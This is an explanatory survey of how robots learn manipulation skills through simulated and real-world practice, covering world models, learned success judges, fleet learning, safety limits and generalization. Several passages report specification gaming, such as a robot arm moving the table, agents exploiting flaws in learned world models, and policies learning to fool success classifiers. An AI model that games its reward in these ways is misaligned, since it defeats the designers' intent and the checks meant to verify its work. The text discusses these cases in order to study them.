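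The training method may have helped the arm learn this. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to learn from sparse rewards in which the program rescores a failed attempt as if the block's final position had been the target. If the arm accidentally bumped the table and moved the block, the program could then use that episode as a successful example of getting the block to its new position.

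It is hard to say whether the simulator or the reward caused the problem. The trick would fail on a real table bolted to the floor, but it might work very well on a light table with wheels, and the reward would still be wrong.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, argue that simulator bugs matter even though the real world has none, because the underlying problem is a false assumption by the designers. Their example is a traffic management system whose designers never considered that the routing software might have security holes. In a supporting case from Lehman and colleagues' collection, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip that worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and depended on quirks of that chip. The argument fits the table example well, since nobody had thought to rule out moving the table. It fits the sinking robots less well,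 because a single trial on a real floor would have exposed their trick.

### Contact, cloth and liquids

Six numbers give a rigid brick's position and orientation, but contact is harder to simulate because the forces between two hard parts can change completely within a fraction of a millimetre. Yin and colleagues used detailed models of each object's surface so that the simulated screw threads would mesh. Even so, when a policy turned a peg by pushing it against the back of the hole, the move often failed on the real arm.

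A towel has no fixed shape, so a simulator has to track hundreds or thousands of linked points, any of which may touch any other. For water or coffee, it has to track many particles that can separate and merge. Engineers can simulate both, but each attempt takes much more computing, and properties such as the stiffness of a particular fabric are hard to measure. Physical Intelligence trained its laundry and espresso skills on real robots, and roboticists disagree about how much of this practice could be done in simulation.

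### Practising inside a learned model

Some researchers replace a simulator's hand-written physics equations with a world model, a neural network that predicts what the cameras will show after the robot's next actions. It learns from recordings, so nobody has to write equations for how cloth moves. But its predictions are reliable only in situations similar to those recordings.

Practice in a learned world model tends to lead towards the model's mistakes, as it does with a reward model. If the world model wrongly predicts success for a plan in which the gripper passes straight through a cup, a program looking for the best plan may choose that one. *Specification Gaming Examples* cites a 2017 paper by Nikhil Mishra and colleagues for this problem, in which planners pick routes through the parts of the environment that the model represents worst. A comment on *Specification gaming examples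 in AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes a case in which an agent practised dodging fireballs inside a learned model of a video game. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the modelled monsters from firing and made fireballs that had begun to form go out.

In *Achieve What You Imagined* (September 2026), Qiao, Wei and colleagues used a world model to improve a real UR5 arm. They started with a network that takes an instruction and generates both a video of the task being done and the actions to do it. After the network was trained on demonstrations, its videos often showed a finished task that its actions would not have achieved. By the end of this training, 50 percent of the imagined videos ended in success, but when a separate world model predicted the results of the same actions, the success rate never exceeded 13 percent at any stage.

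Qiao and colleagues used the mismatch as a reward:

reward = −a × (difference between imagined and predicted video) − b × (difference between the last predicted frame and a picture of the finished task)

where a and b are weights and the program compares the images pixel by pixel. The second term applies only at the end of an attempt. Both video predictors stay fixed, so training can't raise the score by making the imagined video easier to match. Only the actions can change. The arm itself didn't move during this practice.

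| Task on the real arm | Before practice | After practice | π0.5, trained on the same demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a laptop | 22.0% | 68.0% | 56.7% |
| Put the named duck in a basket | 95.0% | 100.0% | 85.0% |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 23.3% | 48.9% | 33.3% |
| Stack four cups | 33.3% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| Average | 43.4% | 75.1% | 61.4% |

The real tests are good evidence that the practice helped. But during training on the laptop task, the reward kept rising while success scores, which a separate network assigned from the predicted images, peaked after about 9 to 11 updates and then fell. The wiping robot showed the same pattern. Qiao and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved into situations the world model predicts badly, so the real arm may not have been getting worse. Tests inside the model can't show whether it was, because they depend on the same predictions.

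### Practice that rewrites programs

Practice can also improve a robot without changing any neural network. *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RPG, in which a language model controls a two-armed robot by calling short programs, or skills, such as "pick" and "push". Practice changes these programs and the written instructions for using them.

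Each round has four steps:

1. The language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, attempts 22 simulated tasks five times each, using only what the real robot could sense. A second copy makes the same attempts with the exact positions of the objects.
2. Another model, Claude Fable 5.1, compares the two sets of attempts, along with videos of related tasks where they exist, and looks for the first thing that went wrong.
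3. It writes a correction to a skill, a new skill or a change to the instructions.
4. The system tests each change on all 22 tasks. A change qualifies only if average success rises and no task loses more than one of its five successes. The system then combines the chosen changes and tests them again.

The score for an attempt is either success or failure. A language model wrote the programs that check for success, and people reviewed them before practice began. The corrected skills can't use exact positions from the simulator, which rules out one kind of cheating.

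The success rate from new starting positions rose from 28.6 percent after the first round to 95.0 percent after the fifteenth. The best system without practice, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro, reached 60.0 percent. The largest increase, from 43.2 to 73.6 percent, came in a round that changed only the written instructions. The new instructions directed the model to track its remaining steps and to act on the information it had instead of requesting more observations.

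Other gains came from fixing ordinary bugs. The skill for lifting an object was supposed to raise it 6 centimetres, but raised it only about 5 and still reported 6. In one comparison, it failed in 12 of 13 uses. After a correction made it measure the actual movement, it worked in all 11. An engineer can read such a correction, whereas a policy update changes numbers in a network, and nobody can interpret those directly.

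After calibration, Wang and colleagues ran the finished system on a real robot. The robot stored a ball in a drawer, folded a towel and passed a bowl from one hand to the other, ten times each, and succeeded in all 30 trials. A system that failed one time in ten would still have about a 4 percent chance of succeeding in all 30.

The towel result is weak evidence about the value of practice. RPG failed 7 of its 10 towel trials in simulation, but the simulated test had stricter rules than the real one about where the corners ended up. The unpractised system with GPT-6 Astra Pro also did worse in simulation, folding the towel in 0 of 10 trials there and 9 of 10 on the real robot. The drawer and bowl tasks are better evidence. RPG failed 4 times across the two tasks, while the unpractised system succeeded in 4 of 10 drawer trials and 1 of 10 bowl trials.

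## Practice on real robots

When a robot practices folding a real towel, somebody has to pick it up and spread it out again after each attempt, whereas a simulator can reset the towel automatically. Somebody also has to judge whether each fold succeeded and stop the arm before it hits the camera stand, for as many hours as the robot needs to practice.

Earlier projects often added equipment to the room to reset the scene and measure the result, according to AIhub's *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning* (2020). That works in a laboratory, but few kitchens have such equipment.

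### Letting one attempt set up the next

Fang, Li and colleagues (September 2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, mostly eliminated resets. They argue that a robot able to restore any scene, including one it has just wrecked, would already have much of the skill it is meant to learn. Their system, FIND, looks at the scene the last attempt left and picks a task that is possible from there.

The robot was a Franka arm at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree. It had eight tasks in four pairs, and each task in a pair undid the other. After putting a cube in the bowl, for example, the arm could practise taking it out, and if it dropped the cube beside the bowl, it could try again.

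Each round works as follows:

1. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, looks at the table and works out which of the eight tasks are possible.
2. A program picks one of them at random, favouring those the robot is bad at.
3. The robot attempts it.
4. The same model compares an image from before the attempt with one from after it, and decides whether the robot succeeded.

That decision is the robot's reward, and it also updates the record that step 2 uses. If p̂ᵢ is the share of the last 20 attempts at task i that the model judged successful, the sampling rule is

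wᵢ = max(ε, 1 − p̂ᵢ)

probability of task i = wᵢ / (sum of the weights of all the tasks possible now)

where ε is a small minimum that keeps the robot from abandoning a task altogether. Suppose three tasks are possible and the robot's recent success rates are 90, 50 and 20 percent. Their weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, so the robot practises them 7, 36 and 57 percent of the time.

The large model that controls the arm, π0.5, stays fixed during practice. A small network learns to add limited corrections to the model's movements, and a critic estimates the value of each movement with and without the correction. The arm uses the correction only if the estimated value is sufficiently higher with it.

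Over five separate training runs, average success on the eight tasks rose from 55 to 71.9 percent. People judged 20 attempts at each task in each run, or 800 attempts for the final figure, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Removing either the preference for weak tasks or the critic's check on corrections made the robot improve much less.

Fang and colleagues counted how often people had to step in during one run of six hours and 456 episodes. They did so 30 times, about once every 12 minutes, and the longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. In 21 cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, in 7 it had left objects that were hard to separate, and in 2 an object was out of reach. Someone still has to stay nearby, but they have far less to do than if every attempt needed a reset.

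The idea of practising without resets is older than FIND. *Leave No Trace* (2017) trained a second policy to undo what the first had done, and MEDAL++ (2023) also learned to do and undo a task. A 2021 approach had a robot learn several tasks at once, so that the end of one could serve as the start of another. In 2025, researchers used a second robot to teach a humanoid, handling its resets and rewards and protecting it from falls. FIND is closest to the 2021 approach, but it uses a general vision-language model to read the scene and judge the result. It shares that approach's main limitation, which is that the tasks have to fit together. A robot could not practise cracking eggs for long this way, because no other task can undo it.

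### When the judge accepts a failure

In a separate test, Fang and colleagues gave FIND's judge 100 pairs of images with human labels, and it got all of them right. Four other models scored between 95 and 98 percent. A perfect score on 100 pairs is compatible with an error rate of about 3 percent, which would mean about 14 wrong rewards in 456 episodes. By the end of practice, the judge put the success rate at 70.4 percent, close to the 71.9 percent that people measured, so it probably didn't overcount successes by much overall. But the researchers did not measure how many failures the judge counted as successes during practice, or how those errors affected learning.

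Two images are usually enough to tell whether a cube is in a bowl, but other tasks are harder to judge. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, reports that learned judges tend to accept failures as successes. In one example, a vision-language model classified 61 of 101 failed runs as successful. Another judge, used on a can-placing task, accepted 26.1 percent of failures. Rewording the judge's instruction using three demonstrations reduced this to zero on the same clips, but the judge then recognised only 68.8 percent of the real successes.

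In a system like FIND, a false success does harm twice. Suppose a robot really succeeds at a task 40 percent of the time, and its judge recognises every success but also accepts 26 percent of failures. The recorded success rate is

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.26 ≈ 0.56

More than a quarter of the rewarded attempts are then failures, and training reinforces the movements that led to them. The sampling weight also falls from 0.60 to 0.44, so the robot practises the task less because it seems better at it than it is.

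A success test's errors can favour a particular mistake. In *CriticHack*, the study in which a robot learned to open the wrong drawer more often, one test accepted 89 percent of the failed attempts that involved the wrong object but only 73 percent of the real successes.

Such errors are hard to find afterwards. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) tested in simulation whether readings from a robot's joints could distinguish false successes from real ones. The readings helped somewhat, but only through speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which are too small for a real robot's sensors to detect.

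### Corrections while the robot practises

Besides resetting the table, people can step in while the robot practises. In HIL-SERL, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, a person watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or is about to do something it can't recover from. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train real robot arms on tasks that many roboticists had thought impractical to learn this way, such as threading a timing belt over pulleys with two arms.

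Before the robot practices a task, the operator spends about five minutes steering it through the task to collect roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. The researchers use these images to train a classifier that detects success and supplies the reward. The classifier is usually more than 95 percent accurate, and the researchers collect extra examples where it makes mistakes. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

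The system keeps human movements in one store and everything from practice in another, and it draws half of every training batch from each store. If the human store holds 3,000 movements and the practice store holds 30,000, training revisits each movement in the human store ten times as often as each one in the practice store. Corrections go into both stores. The robot's own movements, including those that led to a correction, go only into the practice store.

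The way an operator intervenes affects what the robot learns. If the robot grasps a memory card badly and the operator takes over and inserts it, the episode ends with a reward of 1, and the value function may learn that a bad grasp leads to success. Luo and colleagues therefore advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches to finish the task. They found that the robot learned faster when operators made specific corrections and let it explore in between.

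The table compares HIL-SERL with imitation learning. For most tasks, imitation learning used the same number of episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of corrections. For the last two tasks, where corrections were impractical, it used 50 and 200 demonstrations, respectively.

| Task | Practice time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
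| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Clip a cable in place | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Fit the top panel of a shelf | 1 hour | 35% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% |

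Each success rate comes from 100 trials. The robots also worked faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task on average against 9.6 for imitation.

The robot needed human help to learn. On the three tasks where Luo and colleagues removed both demonstrations and corrections, it never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it always flipped the object, but it inserted the memory card only 48 percent of the time and never fitted the dashboard part.

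A second group, at Tsinghua University and unconnected with the Berkeley team, had much less success with the same method. Luo, Wang and colleagues (*ReF-HIL*, 2026) ran HIL-SERL's public code on their own arm with five new tasks. It succeeded in 16.7 percent of attempts at pushing a T-shaped block into place, 6.7 percent at fitting a gear, 1.7 percent at unscrewing a cap, and none at inserting a plug or routing a cable. The group's own method ended with success rates between 91.7 and 100 percent, and reached 90 percent after 18 to 63 minutes of practice.

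The developers of a competing method ran the comparison. They had less reason to tune HIL-SERL carefully, and it might have done better with more practice. Still, the Berkeley results evidently depend on more than the published code.

ReF-HIL uses human movements to define a region within which the robot may search for better movements. Training pulls the robot back towards what people did if it leaves the region, but lets it follow the estimated value alone while it stays inside. When the researchers also penalized departures from human movements inside the region, success at routing the cable after about 70 minutes was 45 percent instead of 90. On the gear task, however, the robot did slightly better with no region, possibly because the human corrections there were inconsistent.

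### Ninety-six robots in one day

A fleet of robots gets more hours of practice each day than a single robot. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, researchers from Tsinghua University, Infinigence AI and the robot maker AgiBot had up to 96 identical two-armed robots share what they learned, an approach they call Collective Experience Learning. In the largest run, the robots packed a phone and its accessories into a box, completing 9,834 episodes in just under seven working hours. A single robot would have needed about 96 days of that length.

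The robots learned by copying their own successes, and the program used their failures to choose which successes to copy most. When a robot failed, the program took roughly the last three seconds of the episode and searched the fleet's successful episodes for the ten that contained the most similar stretch of images and joint positions. It then trained more often on those stretches, along with the second before and after each. For example, if one robot fumbled a charger, the whole fleet could learn from how others had handled a charger in nearly the same position. The robots never copied the failed movements, and the method needs no value function.

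Success at packing the phone rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent. Average success across five tasks, including folding clothes and assembling a stool, rose from 81.0 to 97.3 percent. The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that were not used for practice. The trained policies also outperformed people operating the robots remotely, by an average of 16.7 percentage points.

Human corrections had already raised the average from 36.3 to 81.0 percent before this practice began, so most of the improvement over plain imitation came from people. People also reset the scene and labelled the result after every episode. At FIND's rate of intervention, 9,834 episodes would have needed about 650 human resets, but the robots would have needed a second task to empty each packed box.

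With eight robots, practice lowered success on the stool and phone tasks. With 16, it raised the success rate for phone packing to 86.7 percent, but only when failures guided the choice of what to copy. Copying all the successes equally lowered the rate to 64.2 percent, well below where it started. Every robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets also produced more data. The results therefore don't separate the benefit of more robots from that of more total hours of practice.

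A study in simulation suggests a limit to how much a robot can learn from its own successes. In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that training on these successes added 4.5 percentage points on long kitchen tasks, compared with 11.9 when a language model had told the robot what to do next while it collected them.

Faults are frequent with this many robots. The fleet had 30 faults on 22 robots, and a new disruption about every 22 minutes. Because each robot could restart without stopping the others, faults took up only 1.3 percent of the total time. The researchers estimate that waiting for every robot to finish before each update would have cut the number of episodes by two thirds, mostly because some robots and resets are slower than others.

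### Damage during learning

A penalty for breaking things can teach a robot only after it has broken something, because training uses rewards the robot has already received. Until an arm has cracked a phone screen, its records contain no penalty for cracking one, and nothing trains the value function to predict one. If 1 percent of a beginner's attempts would crack a screen, a run as long as FIND's would crack four or five. Even then, the robot may have to crack several more before training identifies which movement caused the damage.

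A penalty also sets a price that the robot may find worth paying, as in the espresso example. Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the price with a limit:

maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …]

subject to P(a violation during the episode) ≤ δ

where a violation is anything the engineers have ruled out, such as hitting a wall, and δ is the highest probability they will accept. In practice, many methods still use a penalty but adjust it automatically. Training maximises

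return − λ × (probability of a violation − δ)

and raises λ for as long as the robot breaks the limit too often. The engineers no longer have to guess the right price. They do have to choose δ, and 1 percent would have allowed the phone-packing fleet about 98 violations in a day.

This doesn't solve the original problem, because the limit applies to the policy that training is meant to produce, and the robot may exceed it many times during training. To keep it safe while it learns, engineers need information about danger that doesn't come from the robot's own accidents.

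One way to teach a robot what is unsafe is to show it deliberate accidents. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*) gave a simulated robot examples of reaching the goal and of breaking the rules. From these it learned a "safe set", the situations from which it could expect to carry on safely, and it planned its movements to stay within that set. On a real robot, someone would have to stage the violations, preferably with cheap objects.

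The method can make a robot too cautious to learn. With fewer than 125 demonstrations on one task, the simulated robot often failed to reach the goal, and each failure shrank the safe set. Eventually it treated almost everything as dangerous and stayed at its starting point. Quessy and colleagues fixed this by deleting the most recent episodes from its memory when they had gone badly, and 25 demonstrations were then enough. This fix would need care on a real robot, because some of the deleted episodes may contain useful warnings.

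Another approach is to add a recovery policy that takes over and brings the robot back to a safer position when a separate network predicts that the next movement is too risky. The human operator in HIL-SERL does much the same job. Engineers can also put a filter, or shield, between the policy and the motors to block forbidden movements. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses simple geometric rules for this and replays part of a successful demonstration when the arm gets stuck.

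The most dependable limits sit in the motor controller, where learning can't change them. HIL-SERL's controller makes the arm behave as if a spring connected it to the position the policy asks for, and it limits how far away that position can be. If the spring has a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and the limit is 1 centimetre, the arm presses with at most

1,000 × 0.01 = 10 newtons

however wild the policy's request. A similar cap on speed limits the energy of a collision. With these protections, the Berkeley robots practised on a real computer motherboard, which still started up after the trained robot had assembled it. But a fixed limit can't tell one object from another, and a force that suits a memory card could crush an egg.

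Softer hardware also helps. In *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, Hughes (2026) trained a policy in simulation and ran it on a real arm with either a rigid or a flexible gripper. When the table was 6 millimetres higher than expected, the rigid gripper triggered a safety stop in 53.3 percent of attempts and the flexible one in 16.7 percent. The flexible gripper also lifted the object more often, in 63.3 percent of attempts compared with 36.7 percent.

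Those figures measure unsafe contact after training. The phone-packing run gives a rough idea of wear on the robots during practice, with nine hardware faults in about 660 robot-hours, or one every 73 hours. The faults include flat batteries and failed sensors as well as joint problems, so only some of them could have come from a robot's own bad movements. The count leaves out any damage to the phones and boxes.

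### Whether practice belongs in simulation

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the roboticist Kyle Vedder expects most practice to move into simulators. He argues that robots will follow the path of language models, which first learned by imitating huge amounts of text and then improved through reinforcement learning in artificial environments. Imitation alone left language models confidently wrong, and practice with scored answers made them much more reliable. Robots trained by imitation are unreliable too, and Vedder considers it impractical for people to correct them on every new task. He proposes copying real scenes into a conventional physics simulator, practising there and then returning to the real robot.

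In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Karol Hausman and Tobias Springenberg of Physical Intelligence argue that simulated data alone can't prepare a robot for the complexity of physical environments. Hausman adds that a robot that does useful work pays for its own practice, so "the cost of that data collection is basically negative". He expects deployed robots to become a bigger source of data than the internet.

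Vedder's comparison with language models is weaker than it first appears, because a simulated towel only approximates a real one, while a model that practises mathematics is doing real mathematics and a program that passes its tests in training is a real program. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, notes that simulated practice worked for Figure's walking robot but works less well for many other tasks. Yin and colleagues, whose robot arm learned to insert pegs in simulation, describe current approaches of this kind as brittle and say they need a lot of engineering for each task.

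The best evidence for Vedder's side is that robots have learned skills in simulation from almost nothing. Yin's policies learned without demonstrations and inserted a real peg 85 percent of the time. Practice on real robots has no comparable result here, since HIL-SERL never succeeded without human help, and FIND and the phone-packing fleet both started with robots that already succeeded more than half the time. Realistic simulated scenes are also becoming cheaper to build. In 2020, AIhub warned that building a new simulation for every task could be prohibitively expensive. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that turns one physical task into many simulated variations, though the company has a commercial interest in the approach.

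The best evidence for Hausman and Springenberg's view is their own robots' progress on laundry and espresso with RECAP, together with HIL-SERL's work on belts and cables and the fleet's work on phone boxes. These tasks involve cloth, flexible parts or very precise contact, which simulators reproduce badly. Their economic argument is weaker. Paying customers will not tolerate much exploration, and Hausman himself says that tasks where failure could be catastrophic may not be the best ones to deploy robots on yet. Deployed robots still need someone to tell them whether they succeeded.

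None of these studies compared simulated and real practice on the same task with the same amount of human work, so they don't show which is more efficient. They do suggest that simulation or demonstrations can teach a robot a rough skill, which real practice then makes reliable. Vedder would expect better simulators to replace real practice in that second stage too. That already looks plausible for a rigid peg, but for a shirt collar the evidence so far favours practising on real shirts.

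## Whether skills carry over to new objects and places

A robot that practises folding real shirts usually works with a few of them, at one table and under one set of lights. Its owner will want it to fold other clothes in other places.

Changes between training and use test different abilities. A robot handling a shirt, for example, may find it in a new position or start with its arm in an unusual pose. The object or room may be unfamiliar, or someone might word the instruction in a new way. The physics can also change, as when the cloth is more slippery. The largest changes are a new task and a new robot body. Separately, a robot can keep its skill but use it for the wrong goal.

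### One model trained in two ways

The most direct comparison of practice and imitation took place in simulation. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used each method to train OpenVLA, an open-source vision-language-action model, to put a named object on a plate.

Both copies began with the same 140 demonstrations. One copy then learned to imitate 16,000 more from a motion planner, a program that calculates the arm's path. The researchers tried up to 64,000, but success levelled off at about 16,000. The other copy practised with PPO, earning 0.1 points for grasping and holding the right object and 1 point for placing it.

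Both copies trained on 16 objects and 16 table surfaces, with the object and plate in varied positions. The tests introduced changes not included in training. The last two columns of the table show how much of its normal success each copy kept.

| Change | Success, imitation | Success, practice | Kept, imitation | Kept, practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 93.8% | – | – |
| New table surface | 71.9% | 84.4% | 92% | 90% |
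| Strong pattern over the whole image | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65% | 71% |
| New wording of the instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% | 86% | 95% |
| New receptacle instead of the plate | 61.5% | 75.0% | 79% | 80% |
| New object | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58% | 76% |
| New positions of object and plate | 56.8% | 80.7% | 73% | 86% |
| New starting pose of the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% | 43% | 85% |
| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% | 37% | 79% |

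The policy trained by practice did better in every row, but it was already ahead in familiar conditions. With a new table or receptacle, the two policies kept about the same share of their success. The policy trained by practice kept a much larger share than the other when the object was new, the arm started somewhere else or the object moved.

With new objects, most of the difference between the imitation policy and the practised policy arose after the grasp. The imitation policy grasped 82 percent of them but completed the task only 45 percent of the time, while the practised policy grasped 88 percent and completed 71 percent. In one filmed example, the imitation policy kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding.

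### A rerun with better imitation

In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) repeated both kinds of training. Their imitation policy did better than the original, even though it learned from 2,000 demonstrations instead of 16,000 and stopped training much earlier. The table compares the two studies by kind of change. The 2025 averages weight every test in a group equally.

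| Kind of change | 2025, imitation | 2025, practice | 2026, imitation | 2026, practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 94% | 82% | 92% |
| Appearance | 64% | 77% | 74% | 76% |
| Objects, receptacles and instructions | 54% | 73% | 60% | 75% |
| Positions and movement | 40% | 78% | 46% | 82% |

In the rerun, the lead of practice over imitation on changes of appearance shrank from 12 points to 2, so most of the original lead probably came from training the imitation policy for too long. The lead on positions and movement barely changed, going from 38 points to 36.

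The rerun makes this result more credible, but it used the same model, simulator and task, so it doesn't show whether the result holds for others. Poyarkov and colleagues also trained some of their policies only once or twice. Neither study tested the policies on a real arm, where the sim-to-real gap could affect the two differently.

### Mistakes that demonstrations leave out

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the situations a robot meets in practice but not in demonstrations, including its own mistakes. RECAP's gains were explained in much the same way. In this study, the planner's demonstrations contained no missed grasps or moving objects. Plots of the training attempts support the explanation. The practised arm covered more of the workspace and used more gripper angles, while the imitation policy's paths clustered along the planner's routes.

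Recovery matters more in new conditions, where a robot may slip more often. As a hypothetical example, suppose an arm slips in 10 percent of its attempts at a familiar task. It succeeds 90 percent of the time if it can never recover, and 98 percent if it recovers from four slips in five. If it slips in half of its attempts in a new position, those success rates fall to 50 and 90 percent, and the gap between them grows from 8 points to 40.

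If this explanation is right, practice should help most when something displaces the arm or the object, and least when only the scene's appearance changes. Both studies found that pattern. In one especially informative test, the simulator moved the object at the fifth step of the attempt. In the filmed example, the imitation policy carried on as before, while the practised policy corrected its course.

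One result from the rerun fits less well. Poyarkov and colleagues let the finished imitation policy practise for a million steps. Its success rate rose to 87 percent in familiar conditions but reached only 51 percent with new positions and movement. A policy that practised for as long without the extra imitation reached 67 percent on those tests, though it did worse in familiar conditions. Practising on its own attempts was therefore not enough to make the imitation policy robust.

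Poyarkov and colleagues think the imitation training may have made the network harder to change. The policy may also have had fewer mistakes to learn from, since it already succeeded 82 percent of the time when practice began. Demonstrations worked better as a temporary guide, with a penalty that pulled the practising policy towards the imitation policy early in training and faded to zero by step 300,000. After a million steps, the policy trained this way succeeded 93 percent of the time in familiar conditions and 79 percent of the time with new positions and movement.

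Lu and Feng (2026) give a rival explanation in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, based on models that answer questions about images. They argue that reinforcement learning carries over better because the model learns mainly from examples of medium difficulty. When every attempt at a question earns the same score, the model learns almost nothing from it. A model they trained to imitate answers to examples chosen by difficulty did better in new conditions than one trained with rewards.

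Answering a question about a picture doesn't change the picture, so recovery from physical mistakes can't explain why practice helps with that task. Recovery still seems the better explanation for robot arms, because choosing examples by difficulty doesn't obviously explain why practice helps so much more with a moved object than with a new tablecloth. But the rerun's success with fewer demonstrations suggests that the choice of training data matters for robots too. A more decisive experiment would add recoveries to the demonstrations and measure how much of the gap remained.

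### Unfamiliar laundry in a new home

The best-known demonstration on real hardware is the laundry robot that practised with RECAP. Amin and colleagues published a video of it folding 50 unfamiliar garments in an unfamiliar home. It worked for over two hours without interruption, taking about two and a half minutes per garment.

The run shows that the policy can work with unfamiliar clothes in an unfamiliar room, but it is unclear how much practice contributed, because the company reported no success rate for the home and no comparison with the policy before practice. The earlier policy had already learned from a very large number of demonstrations, so it might have folded many of the same garments, though more slowly.

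The company measured its gains on less varied tests. For the version that practised on 11 types of clothing, from socks to jeans, Amin and colleagues measured performance only on the button-up shirt, one of the hardest. This made the measurements less noisy, but we can't tell from the doubled throughput on shirts how much the robot improved at towels or sweaters. The company could measure carry-over by having both policies fold the same unfamiliar clothes in the same home.

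### Bottles, cans and soft bags

The London robot maker Humanoid compared policies from before and after practice, using objects the robot had not practised on. In the company's *KinetIQ Ascend*, published in June 2026, a two-armed robot picks an item out of a cluttered box and hands it to a person. It practised for about three days, only on water bottles.

After the robot practised on bottles, its success rate with them rose from 80 to 98 percent, and its successful picks per hour rose by 85 percent. Picks per hour also rose by 40 percent with snack cans and by 13 percent with small soft bags. The company says the robot was already good with bags, and that bags need a different grasp, which it could not practise on bottles.

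These are the company's own results. The robot hadn't practiced with cans or bags, but its starting policy had learned from human demonstrations with all three kinds of object. The test therefore shows that practice on one familiar object can improve the handling of other familiar objects, not that the robot can handle an object it has never seen. Picks per hour depend on both speed and reliability, so some of the gain with cans could come from faster arm movements that have little to do with the object.

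Neither Humanoid nor The Robot Report's *Humanoid says KinetIQ Ascend reinforcement learning approaches human-level dexterity* (2026) gives the number of trials behind the claimed 98 percent success rate. If there were 49 successes in 50 trials, the true rate could be from about 89 to nearly 100 percent. With 490 successes in 500 trials, the range would narrow to about 96 to 99 percent.

The robot kept some abilities that it didn't practise. It still picked with its left or right arm when told to, even if the box was beside the other arm. In a separate task, moving steel rings from a bin to a conveyor, the robot practised only the picking stage but could still do the rest at the new, higher speed.

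Running a policy faster changes the task, because the gripper closes no faster than before and objects take just as long to fall. When Humanoid raised the speed by a quarter, the average reward dropped from about 0.8 to 0.4. The skill did not carry over to the new timing by itself, but further practice restored the reward. The main evidence on whether skills carry over to different friction and weight comes from robots, such as OpenAI's robot hand, that practised with many simulated values of both.

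### What practice leaves unchanged or damages

Gains can also be largely limited to the practised tasks. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a model that controls several kinds of robot. The model practised in a single simulator, SimplerEnv, with a reward only for success. In tests on other simulated tasks, its success rate rose by 0.7 percentage points on one set of household tasks, by 0.1 points on a hard set for two-armed robots, and from 25.7 to 26.6 percent on tasks with moving objects. Even on altered versions of the SimplerEnv tasks, it rose by only 0.4 points.

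Practice therefore didn't damage the model's other skills, but it barely improved them. The contrast with OpenVLA may come from the models' earlier training. Qwen-VLA had already trained on demonstrations of many tasks, whereas OpenVLA started practice after only 140 demonstrations of the task.

A robot can lose abilities that its reward doesn't cover, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting when the loss is severe. Humanoid saw an example during long practice runs. Its model plans two seconds of movement at a time but carries out only about the first fifth of a second before planning again. To keep the motion smooth, the model had learned from demonstrations to begin each plan by copying the movements already under way. The reward didn't depend on this copying, so the copying gradually broke down. The arm that wasn't needed for the task started to drift, and eventually training failed.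 Humanoid fixed this by adding a separate training term that preserved the copying.

Poyarkov and colleagues describe a similar case from 2022, in which an agent had learned to play Minecraft from videos. When researchers removed the penalty that kept it close to its original policy, reward training made progress at first and then collapsed. One protection, used in both OpenVLA studies, is to leave the large network unchanged and train only a small set of added numbers, called an adapter. Removing the adapter restores the original model but erases what the robot learned from practice.

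Physical Intelligence trained a separate specialist for each of its RECAP tasks and tested it on that task. This meant no single policy had to retain every skill, but the results don't show how well the espresso specialist could still fold a shirt. The later general model, π0.7, matched all the specialists, so one network can hold several practised skills.

A robot may be able to improve quickly at a new task instead of relying on what it already knows. *VLRLA* (2026) trains a model on records of earlier learning, which include attempts and their rewards. The model receives its own recent attempts as input and adjusts its behaviour without further changes to the network. The trained model beat π0.5, the model it was built on, in all 12 simulated tasks, by 12.4 percentage points on average, though only six of those tasks had supplied training records. The robot still needs to attempt the new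 task and receive rewards, so this is closer to very fast practice than to a skill that works immediately.

### Language models in a humanoid body

General-purpose language models can now control a robot body with very little practice on it. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details.

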